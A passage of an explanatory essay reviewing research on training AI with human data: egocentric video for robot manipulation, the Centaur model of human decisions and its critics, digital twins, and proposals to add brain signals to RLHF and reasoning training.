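With mid-training included, the final policy improved the average success rate by 54% over a policy with no pretraining. The paper doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points or proportional, but percentage points seem more likely. It reports a similar gain of over 55% in task completion from human pretraining alone. If that gain were proportional, the policy with no pretraining would have scored about 0.46, well above the 0.30 of the model pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video, and it would be odd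 for pretraining to make the policy so much worse. Each average comes from two training runs with about ten attempts per task, so the overall gain is convincing, but differences on single tasks are less certain.

The matched recordings mattered most when robot data were scarce. In NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), Zheng and colleagues gave the model one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 human ones, and it scored 0.88. Models that had missed either the large pretraining stage or the mid-training failed. The successful model already had some relevant training, because its mid-training had included folding towels. Tested in the same way on unscrewing the caps of water bottles, the model scored 0.55.

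The model's learning also carried over to a robot with different hands. Zheng and colleagues tested the Unitree G1, which has shorter arms and three-fingered hands with only seven degrees of freedom. With mid-training that included some data from this robot, human pretraining raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both test tasks.

### When a few hours of human video are enough

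A developer may want to teach a robot one new thing by showing it a few hours of video. The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, first published in December 2025). The researchers started with π0.5, a model the company had pretrained on data from many kinds of robot. For each of four tasks, they recorded three to five hours of people doing something that the robot data didn't cover.

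They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of this video and the most similar robot data. They treated the person as another robot, with no special method for handling the differences between the two. They didn't try to estimate how open the person's hand was, so the model learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Score without → with human video | Reasoning failures | Dexterity failures |
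|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spices on a rack | A new kitchen | 32% → 71% | 39% → 6% | 29% → 23% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new bedroom | 25% → 50% | 62% → 23% | 12% → 26% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% → 63% | 39% → 13% | 61% → 65% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% → 78% (sorting accuracy) | 52% → 50% | 43% → 15% |

Physical Intelligence describes this as roughly a doubling of performance, but the gain varied a lot between tasks. The success rate for spices more than doubled, while the score for clearing a table rose by only a fifth.

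Most of the improvement came from the robot choosing the right action more often, rather than from moving more skilfully. On three of the four tasks, human video greatly reduced reasoning failures, in which the robot attempts the wrong step or puts something in the wrong place. Dexterity failures, in which it attempts the right step but fumbles it, fell substantially only on the egg task. They became more common on the dresser task, perhaps partly because the robot now got far enough to attempt steps it could fumble.

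Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on less varied robot data. They compared a model with no robot pretraining, models trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and the full model, which had also seen other types of robot. Human video didn't help the model with no robot pretraining or the one trained on 25% of the combinations, and it may have made them worse at the dresser task. The models at 75% and above clearly improved, and the full model improved most.

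Kareer and colleagues explain this by how the model represents images. The model converts each image into a long list of numbers, which they reduced to a point on a two-dimensional plot. Without robot pretraining, images of people and images of robots formed separate clusters, as if the model were learning two unrelated tasks. As pretraining became more varied, the clusters increasingly overlapped. If a human hand and a gripper reaching for an egg produce similar numbers, what the model learns about one can also apply to the other.

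This is plausible, but the plots show only that overlap and performance rose together. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that overlap isn't always necessary. They compared a vision-language-action model with a world-action model, which predicts upcoming video as well as actions. Extra human video improved both models' predictions of robot movement, but brought the human and robot representations closer only in the vision-language-action model.

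### Human video against robot data

This evidence doesn't show that an hour of human video is worth as much as an hour of robot data. Kareer and colleagues found human video nearly as useful as data from the target robot for the egg and dresser tasks. For clearing a table, it was clearly less useful, and worked about as well as data from a different model of robot.

HumanScale made the comparison at a much larger scale. Ma and colleagues pretrained the same world-action model on up to 5,000 hours of either egocentric video or teleoperated robot data. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks and measured its error in predicting robot actions.

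On new recordings of those 15 tasks, the loss was almost the same with human video (0.0067) as with robot data (0.0071). On 25 tasks that neither version had trained on, the loss was about 20% lower with human video (0.0204) than with robot data (0.0254). Adding more robot data hardly helped on these tasks, and the loss stayed near 0.025 at every scale.

HumanScale's abstract overstates this result. It reports a 24% lower loss, and success rates on a real robot 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher, as advantages over robot data, but the paper's detailed results show that these are advantages over no pretraining. The real robot's success rate rose from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from zero to 90% with unfamiliar ones. These gains are impressive, but Ma and colleagues report no such trial for the model pretrained on robot data. They have shown that human video can give better predictions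 than robot data, but not yet that it makes a robot succeed more often than robot data does.

Ma and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with Kareer and colleagues' conclusion that human video helps only after varied robot pretraining, but the two teams used human video at different stages and in very different amounts. Kareer and colleagues added about 14 hours in total during fine-tuning, to teach things that no robot had demonstrated. A few hours in one kitchen are too little to teach a model how human movements correspond to a robot's, so the model needs broad experience first. Ma and colleagues used thousands of hours of human video to provide that experience, then taught the robot's own tasks with robot demonstrations.

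EgoScale supports this reading. Its models improved with more human video even when their only training after that video was on robot demonstrations of the test tasks. Varied robot pretraining therefore isn't essential if there is enough human video.

Variety may matter more than whether a person or a robot made the recordings. Ma and colleagues' robot data came mostly from a limited set of laboratory scenes, which could explain why more of it didn't help with unfamiliar tasks. When Kareer and colleagues made their robot data more varied, the model got steadily better at the spice and table-clearing tasks, even without human video. Human video can lack variety too. Yuan and colleagues found that training only on EgoDex, which shows tabletop scenes, gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the error of training on a similar amount of video from mixed sources.

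Developers can combine human video with robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with HumanScale, added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data and tested the model on 20 real-world tasks without further training. The average success rate rose from 20.0% to 30.5%, a useful gain, though the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

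### Force and touch

Video shows where a hand goes, but not how hard it presses. Someone unscrewing a bottle cap tightens their grip until the cap stops slipping, but their fingers may look the same throughout. Touch also reveals things a camera can't capture, such as whether the fingers have picked up one card or two.

Even visible finger movements are hard to learn from video. On three test sets, Kareer and colleagues' hand tracker misplaced each joint by 25 to 49 millimetres on average. After correcting for the position, orientation and size of the whole hand, the error was still 6 to 9 millimetres, about 20 to 30 times the thickness of a playing card.

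Yuan and colleagues measured which parts of a movement benefit from more video. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. The squared error in predicting the wrist's position fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and the robot. Predictions of wrist rotation and of the fingertips showed no consistent improvement. After fine-tuning, the success rate in a simulated kitchen rose by less than six percentage points, or 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts.

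This is hard to reconcile with EgoScale, in which Zheng and colleagues found that human video helped with tasks that depend on the fingers. One reason may be that they had 11 times as much data. Another may be how each team represented the fingers. Yuan and colleagues' models predicted fingertip positions. Zheng and colleagues tried that too, and found that small errors often produced impossible joint positions and unstable grips. Retargeted joint angles worked more consistently. Leaving out the fingers was worst, because the robot closed its hand too early or held tools too weakly.

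Sensors could supply some of what the camera misses. The gloves in EgoScale's mid-training recorded the positions of 25 joints in each hand, even when the fingers were out of sight, but EgoScale did not use them to record pressure. A touch-sensing glove has pressure sensors on the fingertips and palm, so it can record the moment of contact and how firmly someone holds an object. However, it may also dull the wearer's own sense of touch.

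Surface electromyography (EMG) leaves the hand bare because it uses electrodes on the skin of the forearm to detect the small voltages that contracting muscles produce. The signal generally grows as a person grips harder, even if the fingers don't move. It also depends on where the electrodes sit and how tired the muscle is, so it isn't a direct measurement of force and usually needs calibrating for each wearer. Developers can also record brain activity with EEG during demonstrations, but muscle activity is more directly connected to grip.

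Force readings would need their own form of retargeting. Soft human fingertips mould to an object, so a pressure that works for a person might cause hard robot fingers to drop a glass or break it. The robot also needs touch sensors to adjust its grip as a person does. *T-Rex: Tactile-Reactive Dexterous Manipulation* (*T-Rex* (2026)) is about robot hands that react to touch.

Researchers have begun to pretrain models on recordings of human touch. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier model, Being-H0.8, that learns from both egocentric video and touch. But none of the experiments above trained a model on people's touch or muscle activity, so they don't show how much either would add. The argument for collecting such data rests mainly on the mistakes robots make without it. For example, when EgoScale's robot failed the one-demonstration bottle task, it was usually because it lost its grip after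 removing the cap.

*Ego2Contact* (2026) instead predicts touch from egocentric video. Such a model needs some training examples in which the contact is known, whether from gloves or simulation. If its predictions are accurate enough, developers could record touch for a small share of their video and estimate it for the rest, much as Standard Intelligence did with keystrokes and mouse movements.

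## The case for modelling human thought from recorded choices

A video of someone sorting cards shows what their hands do, but not how they decide where each card goes. Psychologists study decisions by giving people simple choices, often hundreds in a row, and recording every answer. Most of the resulting theories cover only one kind of decision. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan.

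Some researchers think a single model could cover all of these if it learned from enough recorded decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented the best-known attempt, a model called Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (July 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had pretrained on text, and fine-tuned it on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, or about 178 choices per person. Centaur is therefore a test of training on recorded choices in addition to text, not instead of it.

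### Turning choices into text

Psych-101's many tasks include gambles, memory tests and forecasting the weather from tarot cards. Binz and colleagues rewrote each experiment by hand as text so they could train one model on all of them. They acknowledge that this biases the collection against experiments that language can't express.

One of the simplest tasks is the two-armed bandit, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and tries to win as many points as possible. The transcript starts with the instructions, followed by a sentence for each trial. In the paper's example, the machines are B and C, and the sentence for the first trial is "You press C and get –8 points", with brackets around the C to mark it as the person's choice. The person then presses B twice, getting nothing the first time and one point the second.

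To learn from the third trial, the model reads everything up to the opening bracket and gives a probability for each possible next token. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.7 and C a probability of 0.3. The person pressed B, so the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If they had pressed C, it would have been 1.20. The model then reads that the person won a point, which may affect its next prediction, but there is no penalty for failing to predict the point itself. The formula is the usual one with a mask added:

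loss = −(1/N) × Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 1 if token t belongs to a person's choice and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of choice tokens. Psych-101 has about 254 million tokens, or 24 per choice, so most of the text serves only as context. Without the mask, much of the training would teach the model to reproduce instructions and payouts, which come from the experimenters, not the participants.

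Binz and colleagues left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, called low-rank adapters. Binz, Akata and colleagues' preprint *Centaur* (2024) gives the formula for one layer of the network:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, Y is its output, W contains the original parameters and α sets the strength of the adapter. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains 67 million numbers, while L₁ (8,192 by 8) and L₂ (8 by 8,192) together contain only 131,000. The adapters increased the whole model's parameter count by 0.15%, and training them took about five days on one processor.

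### New people, new stories and new tasks

For each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per choice, so lower numbers are better.

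| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. The researchers had specialised models for 32 kinds of task, and Centaur beat them in all but one.

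The new story was a variant of the one used in the two-step task. In the original, people choose a spaceship that takes them to one of two planets, then ask an alien there for treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 includes the spaceship version but not the carpet one, so Centaur had to apply what it had learned about the task's structure.

The slot machine result is less impressive than it looks because the specialised model was a weak baseline. Its loss of 0.98 is hardly better than the 1.10 from guessing at random among three options. Binz and colleagues had taken its settings from a similar task with two options. Llama, with a loss of 0.62, is a fairer comparison, and Centaur still did clearly better.

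The specialised models were also at a disadvantage with new people. Researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, so that they can represent one participant as cautious and another as quick to learn. Here each model used the same settings for everyone, while Centaur could infer a person's habits from their earlier choices in the transcript.

Centaur's predictions also help predict how long people take to choose, although it was not trained to predict response times. People usually take longer over a choice when the options are more evenly balanced. Statistical models that used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's uncertainty and 77% for that of the specialised models.

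### Understanding the task or copying a habit

Someone who has pressed B five times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. A model could therefore predict many choices without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. In some experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models even when the researchers removed the task and left only the history of choices. In others, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the history.

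An analysis in Binz and colleagues' preprint supports the same conclusion. For two experiments, they estimated the noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given how inconsistent people are. Centaur far exceeded this estimate because the usual method ignores patterns that run from one trial to the next. When Centaur had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the ceiling.

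In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur fits people's choices best. They deleted the instructions in one version and everything except the choices in another. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output J. A model that followed this order would predict people's real choices very badly.

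Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions, and again when it was given misleading ones. When it was given only the choices, it still beat them on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. They also found that it did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it was making some use of what they had removed.

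The test with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the transcript still contained the person's real choices. If someone has apparently been told to press J and keeps pressing I, a good model of that person should stop expecting J. Ignoring the instruction could therefore be sensible, although Centaur's success with no instructions at all is harder to explain this way.

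Live Science asked Centaur's authors about these results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but received no response before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and so had not refuted the wider research programme, but that they had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

The most detailed reply has come from researchers outside the original team. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on altered transcripts from 27 experiments. They removed information in stages and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

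- Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage.
- With vague phrases in place of the details, such as "a shape" for "a small white triangle", they did worse than random guessing.
- With only a minimal instruction and the history of choices, they did worse still.

So instructions matter little, as Liu and Ding found, but the models depend heavily on what participants saw and what feedback they received. Xie and Zhu's finding that history is enough held for the two sequential tasks they examined, but not on average across the 27 tasks.

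Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people pick the odd one out from three objects and the trials are unrelated. It did change them in an experiment where people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depends on their previous answer. The models seem to use the order of trials only where it carries information.

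These results make it hard to argue that such models simply repeat people's habits, but they don't show how much of human behaviour habit alone could predict. Giving every option the same probability would match random guessing, so a score below that level means the altered text led the models to assign high probabilities to wrong answers. A model trained on histories alone might do much better. Oh and Gobet tested their own models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, rather than Centaur itself.

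### Why good predictions can make a poor simulation

Researchers would like to use Centaur to try out an experiment before paying people to take part. The model then has to make every choice itself, receiving the result of each one before making the next. In the prediction tests, it was always given the person's real choices up to that point, so a mistake on one trial did not affect the next.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a reversal task. One slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the task these rates swap without warning. People notice after several trials and change machines.

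Now suppose a model uses only the tendency of people to repeat themselves, and gives a 99% probability to whatever the person did last. If someone chooses the first machine 54 times and the second 46 times, switching once, the model gives 99% probability to the right answer on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. It is badly wrong only on the switch, which is the choice the experiment was designed to study. Its average loss is about 0.06, which is excellent. When it generates choices freely, the same model picks a machine at random and stays with it for about 100 trials on average, whether or not the machine pays out.

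Free running also lets errors accumulate. Centaur's own choices become part of the transcript it reads, and an odd run of choices may be unlike anything in Psych-101. Computer-using agents trained by behaviour cloning have the same problem.

Binz and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices on three tasks. On the horizon task, a version of the slot-machine task that measures how much people explore, it averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and explored to a similar degree. On the two-step task, its simulated participants varied as real ones do. Some only repeated whichever choice had just been rewarded, some planned using the links between spaceships and planets, and others did both. In a game about predicting other players' moves, Centaur, like people, predicted human players more accurately (64%) than artificial ones (35%).

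Namazova and colleagues got much worse results. On the reversal task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but switched machines less convincingly when making its own choices. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. However, the choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, not people, so this is only indirect evidence about how well it imitates human behaviour.

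The two teams' results conflict most clearly on the horizon task, which both used. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, since they have more time to benefit from what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur showed neither this effect nor people's shift towards the better machine as their choices ran out. Binz and colleagues had compared total points and a measure of exploration, and found human-like exploration. A model can earn about as many points as people while distributing its good and bad choices quite differently. This may explain part of the disagreement, but not why the two teams' findings on exploration differ.

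Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out the rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur kept following old rules, and stopped following correct ones, far more often than people do. A specialised model was better at both predicting and simulating people's choices. On present evidence, a researcher could use Centaur to suggest which experiments are worth running, but would be unwise to use it in place of human participants.

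### Human choices without human limits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind. In their tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond, according to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025).

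Yet Psych-101 includes a test of memory for digits, and on new people in that test Centaur had a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.94 for the specialised model. Centaur can predict the mistakes people make on lists of ordinary length because it was trained on many examples. But nothing in its design makes it forget, because the whole list stays in its input. Its failure to forget as people do appears only on lists unlike any in its training data.

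In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) think this shows what is missing. Earlier general models of the mind, such as ACT-R and Soar, specify how memory and learning work, and so rule out some behaviour. For example, neither allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as real forgetting if the data contained it. Orr and colleagues therefore call it a model of behaviour without cognition. They also point out that the original participants often saw pictures and worked under time pressure, and that nobody has given people the text versions that Centaur reads.

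Fine-tuning on choices may not be necessary for a close fit. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the two-step task to look up, but did not train them on people's choices. These models came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Binz and colleagues had found that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans, but Da Pelo and colleagues reached high levels of similarity without it. This shows that a good fit is poor evidence of a human-like mechanism, but they tested only one task, so fine-tuning may or may not help on others.

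Binz accepts part of the criticism. When the paper came out, he told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hopes it will serve as a benchmark for new theories.

The paper gives an example of how this could work. People saw ratings of two products from four experts, some more reliable than others, and chose one product. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the transcripts and suggested that people were picking the product with more positive ratings, and following the most reliable expert if there was a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the three in the original study. It scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, but Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule had missed some pattern in the choices.

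The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts brought the score to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, with a formula that is easy to read. This is one small experiment, and people still had to think of the new formula, but it is a good answer to the complaint that an opaque model can't help explain anything.

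### More people or more kinds of experiment

Oh and Gobet's results suggest that collecting more decisions of the same kind would bring little progress towards a general model of thought. Each time they doubled the number of participants while keeping all 160 experiments, the improvement shrank. For their 14-billion-parameter model, successive doublings lowered the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

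Larger models didn't help much either on familiar experiments. Fine-tuning lowered the loss of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, close to the 0.524 Oh and Gobet obtained for Centaur. A model 23 times as large had a loss only 0.019 lower. With larger adapters, the small model matched Centaur despite having less than a hundredth of its parameters.

Oh and Gobet also tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101, taken from a newer collection called Psych-201. The eight models they compared most closely had losses within 0.03 of one another on familiar experiments, but their losses on the new ones ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the larger models were clearly better. The best model without fine-tuning had a loss of 0.87, and only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat it. A larger model trained mainly on text usually predicted new kinds of decisions better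 than a smaller one trained on millions of human choices.

Some of what Centaur learned transfers to new tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside Centaur's training data, fine-tuning improved its predictions by a modest but consistent amount, with an average effect size of 0.28. The paper doesn't directly address the shortcut criticism, but its results make it unlikely that Centaur only memorised the experiments it was trained on.

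The same paper gives a reason to want recorded choices even if text-trained models keep improving. Newer models predict people better straight after pretraining, but the later training that turns them into assistants makes them worse at it. The effect is small but growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap between a pretrained model and its assistant version rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to give correct answers removes human biases and rules of thumb. A developer who wants both a useful assistant and a good model of people may therefore need to train them separately.

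Nobody has yet measured how much a greater variety of experiments would help, because Oh and Gobet changed only the number of participants. Psych-201 would allow a test of variety, but it has an important gap. No participant appears in more than one experiment, so it can't show whether someone who is cautious with slot machines is also cautious with money.

### Models of particular people

Centaur learns how people in general behave and adjusts to each person as it reads their choices. Some researchers want to go further and simulate a named person. A common method is to give a language model information about someone and prompt it to answer as they would.

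Binz and colleagues tested this in 2026 by adding an imaginary interview to the start of each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The interview made almost no difference, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02, even in studies of child development, where age has a known effect. But the transcripts already included the person's earlier choices, and twenty choices between gambles probably predict someone's next choice better than their age does.

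Longer descriptions can do better. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then played the role of each person and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The simulated people, or agents, matched about 69% of the real answers.

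That figure should be compared with how consistently the participants answered. When they repeated the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer only about 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline result of 85%, which is the agents' accuracy relative to people repeating their own answers, not the share of answers they got right. Agents that had only demographic details reached 71% on the same scale, so a two-hour interview closed about half of the remaining gap to 100%.

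Survey answers are also easier to predict than behaviour in a new situation. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Development* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested "digital twins", which are models built from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 studies, the twins were about 75% accurate, no better than models given only demographic details. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

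Both numbers can be true at once. If 80 people in 100 would buy a product, a model that answers "yes" for everybody is 80% accurate but identifies none of the 20 who would refuse. The correlation measures how well the twins capture such differences between people. The personal details did improve the correlation, but it was still weak.

Companies already sell simulated people to businesses that want to test products or messages. Park co-founded one of them, Simile. This raises questions about whether the people simulated gave consent and whether someone could use the simulations to influence them. Buyers also need to know whether a simulation is accurate about individuals or only about groups. A model that gives typical answers may be good enough to estimate how many customers would accept a price rise, but the results so far give little reason to trust its predictions about any one customer.

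## The case for training on signals from the brain and body

A recorded choice shows which option someone picked, but not how close they came to picking another. Two people might both choose the safer gamble, one without hesitating and the other after nearly choosing the riskier one. Response times give some indication of this difference, and some researchers think brain signals could show much more.

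### Actions as a projection of brain activity

Donoso (2026), who works at the Lausanne company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, makes the fullest version of this argument in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. He uses A(t) for everything a person observably does over time and B(t) for their brain activity. He argues that since every voluntary action starts in the brain, A(t) is a projection of B(t), much as a shadow is a projection of an object. Both the text that language models learn from and the ratings used in RLHF belong to A(t).

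Nobody can record all of B(t), but a scanner or headset can produce an approximation, B*(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B*(t) contains parts of B(t) that never appear in A(t), such as values, doubts and rejected alternatives. He wants to supplement ordinary training data with B*(t), not replace it.

His example is a writer choosing their next word. The text shows only the word they chose. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, might reflect how much reward the writer expected from it. Regions at the front of the brain might reflect the writer's confidence in the argument so far and how good the alternatives seemed. A model trained on these signals could learn what the writer nearly wrote and how sure they were.

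The basic idea predates Donoso's work. Donoso cites a 2010 experiment that used EEG reward signals to train a robot, and Gwern's *'brain imitation learning' directory* lists a 2018 essay that proposes imitating the brain as a "middle way" for AI. Donoso's contribution is to apply the idea to valuing and reasoning in general-purpose models.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its "dark matter" is the set of brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These functions include monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy, learning throughout life, coming up with new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. They leave few traces online because they are private or rare; a flash of insight, for example, happens only once.

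As an illustration, they asked leading models from late 2025 to build an app for practising three simple chess endgames. The models wrote competent code but often included impossible positions. Anthropic's Claude Code repeated the mistake after feedback, although it had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. They concede that newer models may not fail in this way. The failure doesn't show that brain recordings are the remedy, since a developer could also reward the model for checking its positions.

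### What the recordings would need to contain

Even if all actions come from brain activity, recordings of that activity may not be useful for training. Suppose Y is something a model should get right, such as which of two answers is better. The argument needs this to be true:

I(Y; B* | A) > 0

Here, *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The formula means that the brain recording must reveal something about Y to someone who already knows everything the person did. The signal must also be strong enough for a model to learn from a realistic number of recordings.

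"Everything the person did" includes not only finished text but also eye movements, cursor paths and thinking aloud, which developers seldom use for training but can record cheaply. Mineault and colleagues also want to collect this kind of data. Brain recordings therefore have to add something to the best behavioural data, not just to text.

When the employee changed her expense claim from £212 to £198, EEG might have picked up an error-related potential as she noticed the mistake, but she would have had to say that the minibar was the reason. The case for EEG is stronger if a colleague briefly doubts the same charge and submits £212 anyway, because EEG might detect that doubt and a screen recording wouldn't.

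Interpreting the signals is difficult because a single brain region takes part in many processes. Donoso links the ventral striatum to expected reward, effort, novelty-seeking and the confirmation of a new rule, so a burst of activity there could reflect any of these. He accepts that inferring a thought from an active region is not straightforward.

Decoders also need training examples. To build one that detects doubt, researchers need moments when they know someone was doubtful, and they usually know this from what the person said or did. But the decoder is valuable only if it still works when the person gives no outward sign, which is when its output is hardest to check.

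### Five ways to record a brain

No single technique records the whole brain quickly, cheaply and in detail. The ratings in this table are Donoso's.

| Technique | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Coverage | Portable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Low | High | Cortex, the brain's outer layer | Yes | Low |
| fMRI | Blood flow and oxygen | High | Low | Whole brain | No | High |
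| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields from electrical activity | Medium | High | Mainly cortex | No | High |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | Voltage, from electrodes implanted on the brain's surface | Very high | High | Cortex near the electrodes | No | High for surgery, low for recording |
| Near-infrared sensing (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen, using light | Low to medium | Medium | Surface of the cortex | Yes | Medium |

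This makes Donoso's proposal harder to carry out, because some of the signals he most wants come from deep structures such as the ventral striatum. Of these five techniques, only fMRI covers the whole brain, but the person has to lie still in a scanner. fMRI is also slow, so the responses to successive words overlap. EEG is fast enough to follow individual words and works outside the laboratory, but it mainly records the cortex.

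Donoso hopes models will learn to predict fMRI activity from EEG. Such a model could apply what it learned from other people's scans, but it couldn't recover anything about a particular person's thoughts at a given moment that left no trace in the EEG.

He also suggests recording heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and facial muscle activity, which may indicate stress, surprise or mental effort. Eye tracking also shows which part of an answer someone was reading when their brain responded.

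### Adding a brain signal to ratings

Donoso proposes two training methods. Reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB) extends RLHF. People still rate a model's answers, but a device records their brain activity as they read. Training then tries to maximise this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the set of parameters of the model in training, and J(θ) is its overall score.
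- x is a prompt from the training set, and y is an answer that the model generates.
- E is the average over many prompts and answers.
- r(x, y) is the usual RLHF reward, based on people's ratings.
- B(x, y) is a number derived from brain activity related to valuing the answer, and α sets its weight.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it.
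- β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

Suppose a model can give two answers to "Can I claim the minibar?" People rate them equally, so each has a reward of 0.8. The brain term is 0.6 for the first answer and −0.2 for the second, perhaps because readers felt uneasy about the second but couldn't say why. If α is 0.5, the first answer scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, before the penalty.

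Training on ratings alone would not favour either answer. If the reference model gives each a probability of 50% and β is 0.2, adding the brain term changes the optimal probabilities to about 88% for the first answer and 12% for the second. The penalty stops the model from always choosing the first.

All of this assumes that B measures something people would want more of, but a flattering answer might produce the same signal as a good one.

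During training, the model will write far more answers than anyone could read while wearing a headset. Another model, trained on a limited set of recordings, would therefore have to predict most values of B, just as the reward model predicts ratings. Its errors would add to the noise already in the recordings.

Donoso also suggests more limited uses of the data. For example, signals of confidence could determine how much each rating counts. This seems a more cautious way to start, because people's stated judgements would still determine which answers the model learned to prefer.

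### Recording people as they reason

The second method, chain of thought from human brain (CoTHB), applies to individual steps of reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, known as a chain of thought. Developers can train them by rewarding good steps as well as correct answers. Donoso would add a penalty based on the brain activity of people working through similar problems:

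J(θ) = E[ r(x, h, z) − β × log( π(z | x, h) / π₀(z | x, h) ) − γ × B(x, h, z) ]

Here x is the problem, h is the reasoning so far and z is a possible next step. The reward r comes from a model trained on people's choices between steps. B now rises when brain activity suggests a step is unreliable, and γ sets B's weight. The other symbols mean the same as before. If nearly every possible next step had a large penalty, the reasoning model could treat this as a sign that its approach was wrong and go back a step.

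Hard problems can take people hours or days, much longer than a recording session, so signals from short puzzles may not teach a model much about long problems. Donoso proposes having the model divide a long problem into short steps and apply what it has learned to each one.

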